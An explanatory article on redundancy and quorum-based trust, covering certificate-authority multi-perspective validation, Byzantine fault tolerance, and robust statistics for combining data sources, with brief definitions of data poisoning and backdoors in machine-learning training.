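# Redundancy and consensus as a security principle: learning only what independent sources agree on

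## What does it mean to trust only what independent sources agree on?

Redundancy is the practice of asking several sources for the same thing. As a security principle, it means accepting only what enough of those sources support. Engineers have applied this rule to unreliable hardware since the 1950s, and researchers now apply it to training machine-learning models. A source is whatever gets one vote, such as a computer, a supplier of data, a web page or a model. A source is corrupted if its contribution could be anything, whether by accident or by an adversary's choice. A system that follows the rule can survive the failure of a single source, and fails only when enough sources go wrong in the same way.

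### A working case: certificates for websites

When a browser opens a secure site, it checks a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's domain name to a cryptographic key. Organisations called certificate authorities sign these files. Before signing, an authority must verify that the applicant controls the domain. It commonly gives the applicant a random value to place on the website or in the domain's DNS records (the internet's directory of names), then checks that the value is there.

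A certificate authority's lookup crosses the public internet, where an attacker can interfere. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which blocks of addresses they can reach, and a network can announce a block that belongs to somebody else. Some routers will then send the victim's traffic to the attacker. If the authority's lookup passes through one of those routers, the authority reaches the attacker's server, finds the expected value there and signs a certificate for a domain the attacker does not own. *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) cites published accounts of two such attacks, on the cryptocurrency services KLAYswap and Celer Bridge. The ballot was a proposal before the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body in which certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules.

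The sponsors were mainly concerned about local hijacks, in which the attacker announces exactly the same block of addresses as the rightful owner. Each router then has two competing routes and picks one, so the attacker receives traffic from part of the internet and the owner keeps the rest. The sponsors argued that routing defences can limit hijacks that spread worldwide, but that local ones remain a significant threat. During a local hijack, however, a lookup from another part of the world may still reach the real server.

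Hence the remedy, multi-perspective issuance corroboration (MPIC). The authority makes its own lookup from a primary location, repeats it from several remote ones, and issues the certificate only if enough of them find the same value. All 22 certificate authorities that voted in July 2024 supported the ballot, and no browser maker opposed it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* set out a gradual tightening:

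| From | Minimum remote points | How many must match the primary | If too few match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2 | 1 | authority may issue anyway |
| 15 September 2025 | 2 | 1 | no certificate |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | 2, across two world regions | no certificate |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | 3, across two world regions | no certificate |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | 4, across two world regions | no certificate |

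The June 2026 row is now in force, and the CA/Browser Forum (2026) left the schedule unchanged in a review draft that September. An authority may use more remote points than the minimum, and with six or more it may tolerate two that fail to match. Six points with two mismatches still need four matches, the same as five points with one mismatch. The sixth point therefore protects against outages but does not raise the number of points an attacker has to deceive.

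The remote points cannot outvote the primary one. In a discussion that the CA/Browser Forum archived, a participant asked about a case where two remote points find the right value and the primary does not. The reply was that the remote points corroborate the primary. So under the present minimum, an attacker has to deceive the primary and three of the four others.

### The principle and its three choices

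In its general form, the principle is to accept a claim only if at least *q* of *n* sources support it, where *q*, the quorum, is larger than the number of sources an adversary could plausibly corrupt. At least one uncorrupted source then supports every accepted claim. That source may still be wrong, so the principle protects against corruption more directly than against error. To use it, a designer has to decide what counts as a source, what counts as agreement, and what to do when too few sources agree.

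Five machines in one building are not independent sources, because an attacker who diverted one cable could deceive them all. The certificate rule therefore counts two checking points as distinct only if they are at least 500 km apart. If they use separate DNS resolvers (the machines that look up names for them), those resolvers must also be at least 500 km apart. Checking points may not share a cache of earlier answers, because an attacker who planted a false answer there could deceive every point that read from it.

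People who had helped write this detailed rule remembered its purpose differently. The "two world regions" in the table are the service regions of Regional Internet Registries, which each allocate internet addresses for one part of the world. Bonjean (2026), in *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC*, asked whether the checking points had to be located in two of these regions or had to use addresses from two of these registries. Dimitris Zacharopoulos of the certificate authority HARICA recalled that the group had wanted different addresses, partly because an auditor can verify them. Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt, another certificate authority, recalled that the group had wanted geographic spread and had used the registries' regions to avoid defining a continent. Henry Birge-Lee, who had done research on such systems, agreed with Gable. He wrote that physical location reflects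 the path of traffic much more closely than administrative records do, and that his research had found enough variety of routes even within a single cloud provider, as long as the machines were far apart. Zacharopoulos accepted the point and asked for clearer wording.

Birge-Lee's argument applies well beyond certificates. Sources are independent only with respect to a particular way of failing. Machines from one cloud company can be independent with respect to hijacked routes but still share that company's software faults. If an attacker steals the password to the domain's DNS account and plants the value there, all the checking points will report it, however far apart they are.

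How closely sources must agree depends on what is being checked. A remote point must find the same random value as the primary. The authority also checks a second kind of record, in which a domain's owner can name the authorities allowed to issue certificates for it. For this record, the remote answer must also amount to permission, but it need not be identical to the primary's. In some circumstances, the authority may count a failed lookup as corroboration. The looser test makes sense because two differently worded records can grant the same permission, but somebody has to interpret them, and an attacker can target that interpretation.

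Most data resemble the second case. Two honest sensors will rarely report the same temperature to the last decimal, so a designer has to set a tolerance or take a middle value. Two honest web pages can state the same fact in different words. A looser test accepts more honest agreement, but it also makes it easier for a false claim to pass as a variant of a true one.

When sources disagree, a majority rule accepts what more than half of them support. A designer who wants more safety can set a higher quorum, up to unanimity, but each increase makes true claims easier to block. For example, if there are five sources and the uncorrupted ones always support the true claim, an adversary facing a majority rule has to corrupt three sources either to push a false claim through or to block a true one. Under unanimity, the adversary has to corrupt all five to push a false claim through but only one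 to block a true one.

| Support required | Corrupted sources needed to force a false claim | Corrupted sources needed to block a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 1 | 5 |
| Majority (three) | 3 | 3 |
| Four of five | 4 | 2 |
| Unanimity | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row always add up to six, or *n* + 1 in general, so with a fixed set of sources, increasing resistance to false claims reduces resistance to sabotage by the same amount. The right quorum depends on how much harm each failure does. A high quorum is reasonable for issuing certificates, because a wrongly issued one lets a thief impersonate a bank, while a refused one only delays the applicant.

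When no claim reaches the quorum, the system can abstain (give no answer) or fall back on something else, such as a default or a source the designer trusts more than the rest. The certificate rule has used both. For the rule's first six months, an authority that failed to get corroboration could still rely on its primary lookup alone, which let operators find problems without interrupting service. Since September 2025, the authority has had to abstain. It may retry immediately and without limit, but it may not count corroborations from earlier attempts, because an attacker could then deceive the remote points one at a time and combine the results.

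### Random faults and chosen ones

The mathematics of majority voting in machines began with the problem of component failure. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952) treated error as an essential part of computation to be designed for, whereas others had seen it as an accident to be avoided. He asked how to build a reliable machine from unreliable components. One of his answers was to run several copies of a component and take the majority of their outputs.

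Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out the simplest case. Three identical units compute the same yes-or-no output, and a voting circuit passes on the majority. Suppose that each unit fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that the voting circuit never fails. The vote goes wrong if exactly two units fail, which can happen in three ways and has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three fail, which has probability *p*³. Adding these gives

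P(wrong majority) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

With *p* = 0.1, the vote fails with probability 0.03 − 0.002 = 0.028, so tripling the equipment cuts the failure rate from one in ten to about one in thirty-six. The failure rate falls by a much larger factor when the units are better. At *p* = 0.01, it drops from one in a hundred to about three in ten thousand. At *p* = 0.5, voting makes no difference, and above that it increases the failure rate (0.6 becomes 0.648). Redundancy cannot make up for sources that are wrong more often than right, because voting amplifies whatever tendency the units already have.

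The size of the unit that gets one vote also matters. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer with a 0.37 probability of running for as long as its average time to failure. By their formula, using three whole copies with a vote at the end lowers that probability to 0.31. Dividing the computer into about 67 modules, triplicating each one and voting after every module raises it to 0.95, with a little over three times the original equipment. Each module is far more reliable than the whole machine, so it is reliable enough for voting to help, and voting after every module removes errors before they can pile up.

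The voting circuits can fail too. If a three-input voting circuit errs at random with a probability of one sixth or more, its output is less reliable than its inputs, however good they are. Lyons and Vanderkulk assumed voting circuits that were correct with probability 0.999, and triplicated those as well so that no single voting circuit could make the machine fail.

All these figures assume that units fail independently, but an adversary can choose which units to corrupt. An adversary who corrupts two of the three units gets the wrong answer every time, so the 0.028 figure does not apply. The outcome depends on whether the adversary can corrupt two units or only one.

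The gap between protection against accidents and protection against an adversary widens as sources are added. If each unit fails independently with probability *p* = 0.1, a majority fails with probability 0.0086 among five units and about 0.0003 among eleven. An adversary must corrupt three units out of five, or six out of eleven. Each extra pair of units therefore multiplies the protection against accidents but gives the adversary only one more unit to corrupt, and even that assumes that corrupting one unit doesn't make the next easier to corrupt.

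Adversaries can also make the sources they control agree. Suppose three units each report a four-digit number. If two break at random, they will seldom report the same wrong number, so the vote usually produces no majority and the operator learns that something is broken. If one adversary controls two of them, both will report the same wrong number, and the result will look like an ordinary success with one faulty unit. A corrupted participant can even report different things to different observers, which computer scientists call a Byzantine fault. When participants must reach agreement among themselves, guarding against such faults requires a stricter threshold than a simple majority.

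For these reasons, security guarantees usually specify a limit, *f*, and the output is correct as long as no more than *f* sources are corrupted. Using such a guarantee doesn't require an estimate of how likely an attack is, but it requires a reason to believe that *f* is large enough, and no voting formula can provide that reason.

### The same principle in machine learning

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters using a set of examples, the training data. For each batch of examples, the training program measures how wrong the model's outputs are and computes the gradient, a list of how quickly the error would rise or fall as each parameter increased. The program then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that should reduce the error, and repeats the process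 many times. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller set of examples, to give it a particular skill or manner.

Ordinary training does not require sources to agree. The program averages the gradients of the examples in a batch, so each example affects the parameters whether or not any other example supports it. This can help a model learn a rare fact that appears in only one document, but it also makes the model vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker changes its behaviour by adding, altering or removing training data. For instance, an attacker might edit a web page that a developer will later collect. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests are likely to miss it because testers have no reason to use the trigger.

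A language model is trained on text to compute a probability distribution over the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.92 and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. To write a passage, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Because models output probabilities, they can agree to different degrees. If a second model gives "Paris" 0.60, both models give it at least 0.60, but a token has almost no joint support if one model gives it 0.30 and the other gives it almost nothing.

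In research on data poisoning, a certificate is a proof that no corruption up to a stated size could have changed the model's output for a given input. For example, a certificate of size nine for a photograph of a stop sign would mean that an attacker could not have changed the model's label for that photograph by altering nine training examples, whichever ones they chose and however they altered them. The certificate does not cover attacks that alter more than nine examples, and it does not apply to other photographs.

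## How many corrupted participants can a vote withstand?

The number depends on who counts the votes. Suppose a trusted party collects answers to a question with one right answer, and every honest (uncorrupted) voter gives it. If up to *f* voters may be corrupted, the trusted party needs 2*f* + 1 voters, so that the *f* + 1 honest ones outnumber the rest. With only 2*f* voters, the two sides could tie. Schneider (1990), in *Replication Management using the State Machine Approach*, gave this threshold for replicas, which are computers that each run a copy of the same service. He also gave a lower threshold of *f* + 1 for replicas that stop when they fail, because any answer that arrives from them is right.

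When there is no trusted party to count the votes, each participant has to count them itself. A corrupted participant may then send different votes to different participants, a form of Byzantine fault, and two honest participants may both count correctly and still reach opposite results. To rule this out when *f* participants are corrupted, a group that does not use digital signatures needs at least 3*f* + 1 participants.

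### The Byzantine generals problem

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents the difficulty as a story. Several divisions of the Byzantine army surround an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a common plan, but some of them may be traitors who send whatever messages they like.

The generals could each announce an opinion and follow the majority, as long as all the loyal ones counted the same list of opinions. The problem therefore reduces to getting one general's message to all the others reliably. Lamport and his co-authors called the sender the commander and the receivers his lieutenants, and set two requirements:

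- **Consistency:** all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **Obedience:** if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

The obedience requirement is needed because the lieutenants could otherwise achieve consistency by agreeing in advance to retreat whatever they heard. Once the generals have a method that meets both requirements, each takes a turn as commander and uses it to send his own opinion. All the loyal generals then hold the same list of opinions and can take a majority.

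In a real system, the commander might be a sensor and the lieutenants the computers that read it. The computers have to compare what they received even if a single wire connects them all to the sensor because, as Lamport and colleagues pointed out, a faulty sensor can put out a borderline voltage that some computers read as 0 and others as 1.

### Why three generals cannot cope with one traitor

The basic version of the problem uses "oral" messages, whose contents are entirely under the sender's control. A lieutenant who passes on an order can therefore misreport it, and the recipient cannot verify the order from the message alone. The problem also assumes that every message arrives, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that he can tell when an expected message has not come.

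Suppose a loyal commander orders two lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2, a traitor, tells Lieutenant 1, "He said retreat." To obey the commander, Lieutenant 1 must attack.

Now suppose that the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports, "He said retreat." Lieutenant 1 has received exactly the same messages as before, so he must again attack. Lieutenant 2 has an order to retreat and a report from Lieutenant 1 that the commander said attack. For all he knows, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 is lying, so he must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants do opposite things, which breaks consistency.

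More rounds of messages do not help if the traitor lies consistently. Roughgarden (2021) explains informally in his lecture notes that an honest participant may be able to work out that one of the other two is corrupted, but not which, because either could be framing the other. Lamport and his co-authors warned readers to distrust such informal arguments, including their own, and referred them to a rigorous proof in their earlier work.

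The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some method let six generals withstand two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, which the method can withstand, so the three would reach agreement. Three generals cannot do this with a traitor among them, so no such method exists for six. The same argument rules out any method for 3*f* generals with *f* traitors.

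Approximate agreement needs 3*f* + 1 participants, just as exact agreement does. Lamport and his co-authors considered generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of the time a loyal commander sets. They showed that if three generals could do this with one traitor, they could also solve the original problem, which is impossible. The commander would send 1:00 to mean attack and 2:00 to mean retreat. A lieutenant who settles on a time of 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who settles on 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant with a time in between asks the other what he decided and copies him, or retreats if the other is undecided too. Two loyal lieutenants' times are never more than ten minutes apart, so one cannot be in the attack range while the other is in the retreat range. They would therefore always make the same decision.

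### Four generals and one traitor

With a fourth general, a simple method works. The commander sends his order to all three lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other two what he received. Each lieutenant then has three reports, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and obeys the majority. If a message fails to arrive, or there is no majority, "retreat" is the default.

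The table shows the messages in two cases. In the upper two rows, a loyal commander orders an attack, and Lieutenant 3 is a traitor who reports "retreat" to the other two lieutenants. In the lower three rows, the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and the other two to retreat.

| Traitor | Receiving lieutenant | From the commander | From colleagues | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
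| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | attack (from 2), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | retreat (from 2), retreat (from 3) | retreat |
| Commander | 2 | retreat | attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | retreat |
| Commander | 3 | retreat | attack (from 1), retreat (from 2) | retreat |

When the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and at most one false one. When the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they received, so they all end up with the same three reports. Lieutenant 1 retreats even though the commander ordered him to attack, which is acceptable because lieutenants only have to obey a loyal commander.

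With more traitors, a lieutenant cannot trust his colleagues' reports directly, because a traitor could tell each colleague something different. The method therefore repeats, with each lieutenant acting as commander for his own report and using the version that withstands one traitor fewer. The number of messages rises quickly. Four generals exchange nine messages to withstand one traitor, but seven generals exchange 156 to withstand two.

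Even a perfect solution guarantees only agreement on what a participant sent. If a faulty radar reports the same wrong position to every computer, they will all agree on it. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommended using several radars as well as several computers for important inputs.

### What signatures change

A digital signature is a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. If the commander signs his orders, three generals can cope with one traitor. A traitorous lieutenant cannot turn a signed "attack" into a signed "retreat", so his loyal colleague holds only one valid order and obeys it. A traitorous commander can still sign two different orders, but once the lieutenants exchange them, each sees the conflict and knows that the commander is the traitor. They can then follow any rule they agreed on beforehand, such as retreating if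 the orders conflict.

When there are more traitors, they could hold back a second signed order and show it to only one loyal lieutenant at the last moment. To prevent this, each lieutenant adds his own signature before passing an order on, and an order that arrives in the last round must carry the signatures of *f* lieutenants. If the commander is a traitor, at most *f* − 1 of those lieutenants can be traitors too, so at least one lieutenant who signed is loyal and has already made sure that everyone received the order.

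This method works for any number of traitors, but if the generals then vote on a plan, a traitorous majority will win. Decentralized Thoughts (2021), a blog on distributed computing, adds that the result applies only if the participants do not have to prove their decision to outsiders. A service that answers outside users must prove its decisions to them, so it tolerates fewer corrupted members.

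The method also assumes that a participant can tell when a message is not coming. On the internet, a silent computer may have failed or may only be slow. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied networks where delays are only partly predictable, including ones where a limit on delay exists but the participants don't know it. They found that the minimum in these networks is 3*f* + 1 participants, even with signatures.

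### Why any two large groups share an honest member

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a method for running a replicated service on such a network. If a bank stores its accounts on several replicas, for example, all the replicas must process requests in the same order, because the order of two withdrawals can determine which one succeeds. One replica, the primary, numbers each request, and the others check that it has not given two requests the same number.

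With *n* replicas, the system can wait for at most *n* − *f* replies, since *f* corrupted replicas may never answer. But the replicas that did not answer may be honest and merely slow, in which case *f* of those that did answer could be corrupted. The remaining *n* − 2*f* honest replies must outnumber the *f* corrupted ones, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

Each step of the method then requires the support of 2*f* + 1 replicas. Two groups of that size have 4*f* + 2 places between them, but there are only 3*f* + 1 replicas to fill them, so the number of replicas in both groups is at least

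(2*f* + 1) + (2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1.

At most *f* of these replicas can be corrupted, so at least one is honest. That replica will not support two conflicting requests, so the two cannot both gain enough support.

For *f* = 1, there are four replicas, A, B, C and D, and each step needs three of them. The groups {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} share B and C, at most one of which is corrupted. Suppose A is a corrupted primary that tells B that request number 7 is a payment to Ann, and tells C and D that it is a payment to Bob. Ann's payment can get support only from A and B, which is one too few. Bob's can get support from A, C and D and may go ahead. A cannot get both payments accepted, however it divides its messages. If it withholds its support so that neither is accepted, the others can replace it as primary.

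Lecture slides from the University of Washington show how this fails with three servers and groups of two, when server 1 is corrupted. All three servers store the value "A". The value then changes to "B", and servers 1 and 2 confirm the change, but the message to server 3 goes missing. When somebody later reads the value, servers 1 and 3 both reply "A", and the reader accepts an outdated answer because the two groups have only the corrupted server in common. Requiring all three servers to reply would prevent this, but then one silent server could stop the system.

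Replacing the primary is a harder problem, because the new primary has to find out which requests the replicas have already processed. Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explained that a simple majority could give the wrong answer. The *f* corrupted replicas, and another *f* honest ones that the old primary had misled, might all report the wrong request for a given number and outnumber a single honest replica with the right information. Each replica therefore has to back its report with matching signed messages from 2*f* + 1 replicas. A false report cannot meet this requirement, because at least one honest replica would have had to sign two conflicting messages.

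A user of the service needs only *f* + 1 matching replies, since at least one comes from an honest replica, and an honest replica replies only after the group has agreed. The user acts as the trusted party who counts votes. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) uses this to divide the work between two sets of machines. One set of 3*f* + 1 machines agrees on the order of requests. A second set carries them out and needs only 2*g* + 1 machines to withstand *g* corrupted ones. Fewer machines therefore run the expensive part, which may need several separately written programs so that one bug does not affect every machine.

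| Who has to agree | Minimum for *f* corrupted | *f* = 1 | *f* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: a trusted party counts votes on a question with one right answer | 2*f* + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Participants, without signatures | 3*f* + 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Participants, with signatures and known limits on delay | *f* + 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Participants, with signatures but uncertain message delays | 3*f* + 1 | 4 | 7 |

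The *f* + 2 in the third row is the smallest group size that guarantees two honest members, since a single honest member would have no other honest member to agree with.

These protections can work without slowing a system much. Castro and Liskov built a file service with their method and found it only 3% slower than a standard one without replicas. They assumed, however, that replicas fail independently, and recommended giving each one different software, a different administrator and a different password. Yin and colleagues pointed out that replication can also make confidential data less safe, because each added replica is another machine an attacker might steal it from, and voting on the answers doesn't prevent that theft.

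### What carries over to learning

In machine learning, a single program usually collects the contributions and trains a single model. If the developer controls that program, the developer acts as the trusted party. A corrupted data supplier then has only one recipient and cannot send different versions to different recipients, so the milder threshold applies. With five suppliers, a developer could hope to withstand two corrupted ones, whereas five participants who had to agree among themselves without signatures could withstand only one. Conflicting messages become a problem again if participants train a model together without a central coordinator.

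The 2*f* + 1 threshold also requires a question with one right answer, and this condition carries over less well. Lamport and colleagues noted that majority voting relies on all working computers producing the same output. To ensure this, Castro and Liskov required every replica to start in the same state and to compute the same result from the same input. If each replica uses its own clock to record when somebody last opened a file, their records will soon differ. Liskov described an earlier system in which the primary chose the time and sent it to the others.

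Data sources have no such remedy. Two honest organisations that collect photographs of street signs will have different photographs, and two honestly trained language models will give different probabilities to the same word. A developer could remove the differences by making every supplier copy the same collection, but the suppliers' agreement would then be worthless as evidence.

A single wrong digit is enough to expose a corrupted machine among replicas, but exact matching can favour the corrupted participants when they are data sources. Suppose that three honest thermometers report 19.8, 20.1 and 20.4 degrees, and an adversary makes two others report 23.0. Only the false readings match. With a tolerance of one degree, the honest readings would form the larger group, but the adversary could join it by reporting 20.7 instead. Methods for learning therefore need other ways of measuring agreement.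 For example, Krum, a rule for combining gradients, selects one that is close to many others, and consensus sampling, a method for combining language models, uses the probabilities that several models assign to the same output.

Honest disagreement also reduces the number of corrupted sources that a vote can withstand. If eleven sources vote on how to label a photograph and all the honest ones agree, the right label wins even with five corrupted sources. But if the photograph is blurred and only two sources are corrupted, the nine honest ones might split five to four in favor of the right label. The two corrupted sources can then vote with the four, and the wrong label wins by six votes to five. A vote among 2*f* + 1 data sources is therefore guaranteed to withstand *f* corrupted ones only if all the honest sources agree.

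## How can measurements be combined when some are false?

Measurements rarely match exactly, even when none are false, so a system that combines them usually estimates a central value instead of looking for identical answers. Suppose eleven thermometers measure a tank that is at 10 degrees. Nine report 10 degrees and two report 1,000. The mean is (9 × 10 + 2 × 1,000) ÷ 11 = 190, which is 180 degrees too high. The median, the middle reading when all eleven are in order, is 10.

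Each reading shifts the mean in proportion to its distance from the others, so a single reading that is wrong enough can move the mean by any amount. If the two false readings were each a million, the mean would be over 180,000. The median would still be 10, because it depends only on how many readings lie on either side of it.

False readings can still move a median slightly when the honest ones differ. Suppose the nine honest thermometers report 9.2, 9.4, 9.6 and so on up to 10.8. Their median is 10.0. Adding two false readings raises it to 10.2 whether they are both 11 or both 1,000, so the adversary gains nothing by exaggerating. The median stays within the range of the honest readings as long as most readings are honest.

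### How much corruption an estimate can withstand

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of the data that must be corrupted to move the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. The table gives the breakdown points of the mean, the median and a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the readings from each end and averages the rest.

| Estimate | Method with eleven readings | False readings that can push it anywhere | Breakdown point in a large dataset |
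|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average all eleven | 1 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | drop two from each end, average seven | 3 | the share dropped from each end |
| Median | take the sixth | 6 | 50% |

The median is more robust than the mean but can be less precise. If all the readings are genuine and follow a normal distribution (a bell-shaped curve), the median needs about 57% more readings than the mean to be equally precise. A trimmed mean loses less precision but tolerates fewer false readings. Both can mislead when genuine data are lopsided. For example, a few very high incomes raise a country's mean income well above its median, and a rule that discards extremes would leave out incomes the mean is supposed to include.

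No rule can withstand the corruption of half the data. Suppose five thermometers report 10 degrees and five report 1,000. Either group could be the corrupted one, and because the readings are the same in both cases, any rule must give the same answer. In one of the two cases, that answer is wrong by at least 495 degrees. An adversary can make the error as large as it likes by moving its readings further away. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes the same symmetry for whole datasets. If the false half has exactly the same distribution as the genuine half except for a large shift, nothing in the data reveals which half is genuine.

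### Why some error remains however much data there is

An estimate can be inaccurate long before it breaks down. To study accuracy, statisticians use Huber's contamination model, which dates from 1964. Each data point comes from an honest distribution *P* with probability 1 − ε, and from some other distribution *Q* with probability ε. The data as a whole therefore follow the distribution

(1 − ε)*P* + ε*Q*.

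The adversary may choose any *Q*. The fraction ε counts data points rather than suppliers, so if an adversary controls one supplier that provides a fifth of the data, ε is 0.2.

More data reduces random error. If uncorrupted thermometers scatter around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the mean of 100 uncorrupted readings is typically wrong by about 0.1 degrees, and the mean of a million by about 0.001. But more data does not reduce the error caused by corrupted readings, because they increase along with the uncorrupted ones.

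To see how much error must remain, suppose that ε is 0.01 and that the true temperature is either 20.000 or 20.025 degrees. The bell curves for these two temperatures almost coincide. Whichever temperature is true, the adversary can place its false readings where the other temperature's curve is higher, so that the combined data follow the same distribution in both cases. Even an unlimited number of readings would reveal only that distribution, so no method could tell which temperature is right. The safest answer is halfway between them, which is wrong by about 0.0125 degrees in either case.

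When a small fraction ε of the readings of a single quantity are false, no method can guarantee an error below about 1.25ε standard deviations. With plenty of data, the median achieves this limit. An adversary moves it furthest by putting every false reading on the same side, and that shifts it by about 1.25ε standard deviations.

### Why many dimensions make the problem harder

Machine learning mostly deals with long lists of numbers. A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 brightness values, and a gradient has one number for every parameter in the model. The number of values in a list, *d*, is its dimension, and each list is a point in *d*-dimensional space.

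The obvious extension of the median is to take it separately for each coordinate, which here means for each pixel. An adversary can then move every one of these medians with the same false points, because a single false photograph can be too bright in all its pixels at once. If each coordinate is wrong by about ε, the distance between the estimate and the true centre is, by Pythagoras's theorem,

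√(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = ε√*d*.

With ε = 0.01 and *d* = 10,000, this is 0.01 × 100 = 1.

As a simplified example, suppose that each of the 10,000 pixels in an honest photograph varies independently around its average, with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary contributes 1% of the photographs, and in each of them every pixel is exactly one standard deviation too bright. No single pixel looks suspicious, because many honest pixels are brighter. Each false photograph is also √10,000 = 100 from the centre, about the same distance as a typical honest one. Yet the false photographs move the ordinary mean by 0.01 in every pixel, a total distance of 1. Taking the median of each pixel separately results in a slightly larger shift.

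A program that discards distant points would therefore not find these photographs. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, can also be wrong by about ε√*d*. In 1975, the statistician John Tukey proposed a median that withstands such attacks. Roughly, it is a point so central that any plane through it leaves a large share of the data on each side. However, the best known algorithms for finding it take time that grows exponentially with the dimension. Faster approximations to such estimates work poorly in high dimensions, according to *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017).

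### Filtering out the points responsible

One weakness of the false photographs in the example is that they are all wrong in the same direction. The average brightness of an honest photograph varies very little, with a standard deviation of only 0.01, because its bright and dark pixels mostly cancel out. The average brightness of each false photograph is too high by 1, or a hundred standard deviations.

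Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, used this weakness to build an efficient method whose error does not grow with the dimension. They assumed a stronger adversary than the one in Huber's model. It can inspect all the honest points, delete some of them and put false ones in their place. In the simplest version, the honest data are Gaussian and have a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 1 in every direction. A direction can be any weighted combination of the coordinates, such as overall brightness. The method works as follows:

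1. Discard any points that are implausibly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean of the remaining points, and find the direction in which their variance differs most from 1.
3. If the difference is below a threshold of about ε log(1/ε), return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean in that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are far more points than a Gaussian distribution would produce, and remove all the points beyond it.
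5. Go back to step 2.

In the example, the false photographs raise the variance in the direction of brightness from 1 to about 100. Almost all the honest photographs lie within 6 units of the mean in that direction, while the false ones are 99 units away, so a single round removes the false ones.

A more careful adversary would make its photographs only slightly too bright. Suppose that it takes photographs that look honest and shifts them all by a distance *s* in the direction of brightness. This moves the mean by ε*s* and increases the variance by about ε*s*². With ε = 0.01 and *s* = 2, the mean moves by 0.02 and the variance rises by 0.04. The threshold is 0.01 × log(100), or about 0.046, so the method would stop without removing these photographs. In general, the attack stays below the threshold only if *s* is at most about √log(1/ε), which limits the movement of the mean to

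ε√log(1/ε).

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved this error bound for their method, up to a constant factor. The threshold can't be much lower, because the adversary could change the variance by a similar amount just by deleting the most extreme 1% of honest points.

The method also removes some honest points, but each round provably removes more false points than honest ones. The data therefore become cleaner every round, and the process must end.

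The table compares the two approaches for ε = 0.01, leaving out constant factors.

| Dimension | Separate medians, ε√*d* | Filtering, ε√log(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.02 |

An error of 1 matters if it all lies in one direction. If a program's estimate of the centre were too bright by 1, the program would rate an average photograph as darker than 84% of all photographs. With an error of 0.02, the figure would be 51%.

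The guarantee requires at least on the order of *d*/ε² data points. For 10,000 dimensions and 1% corruption, that is a hundred million, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the developer also has to estimate the variance of the honest data in each direction, the requirement grows with *d*² instead and reaches a trillion.

The method also depends on knowing what honest data look like. It recognises false points because a Gaussian distribution would not produce so many extreme values in one direction, but real photographs include honest extremes, such as night scenes and snowfields. If the developer knows only that the honest variance is at most 1 in every direction, the false points can add about 1 to the variance without looking implausible. The same arithmetic then allows an error of about √ε, or 0.1 for 1% corruption. This is five times worse than in the Gaussian case, but it still does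 not grow with the dimension. Diakonikolas and colleagues reported that they had since extended their approach to weaker assumptions of this kind and tested it on real and synthetic data.

### Weighting points by how well they agree

Other methods measure agreement more directly. *SNAP* (Jiang and Nienkötter, 2026) proposed adding up each item's distances to all the others and giving more weight to items with smaller totals. Among the eleven thermometers at the start of this section, an honest reading of 10 has a total distance of 2 × 990 = 1,980, while a false reading of 1,000 has a total of 9 × 990 = 8,910, so the false readings get much less weight. The method needs no estimate of ε and works for any items whose distances from one another can be measured, including rankings. In the paper's tests on averaging vectors, it did better than a standard algorithm for the geometric median.

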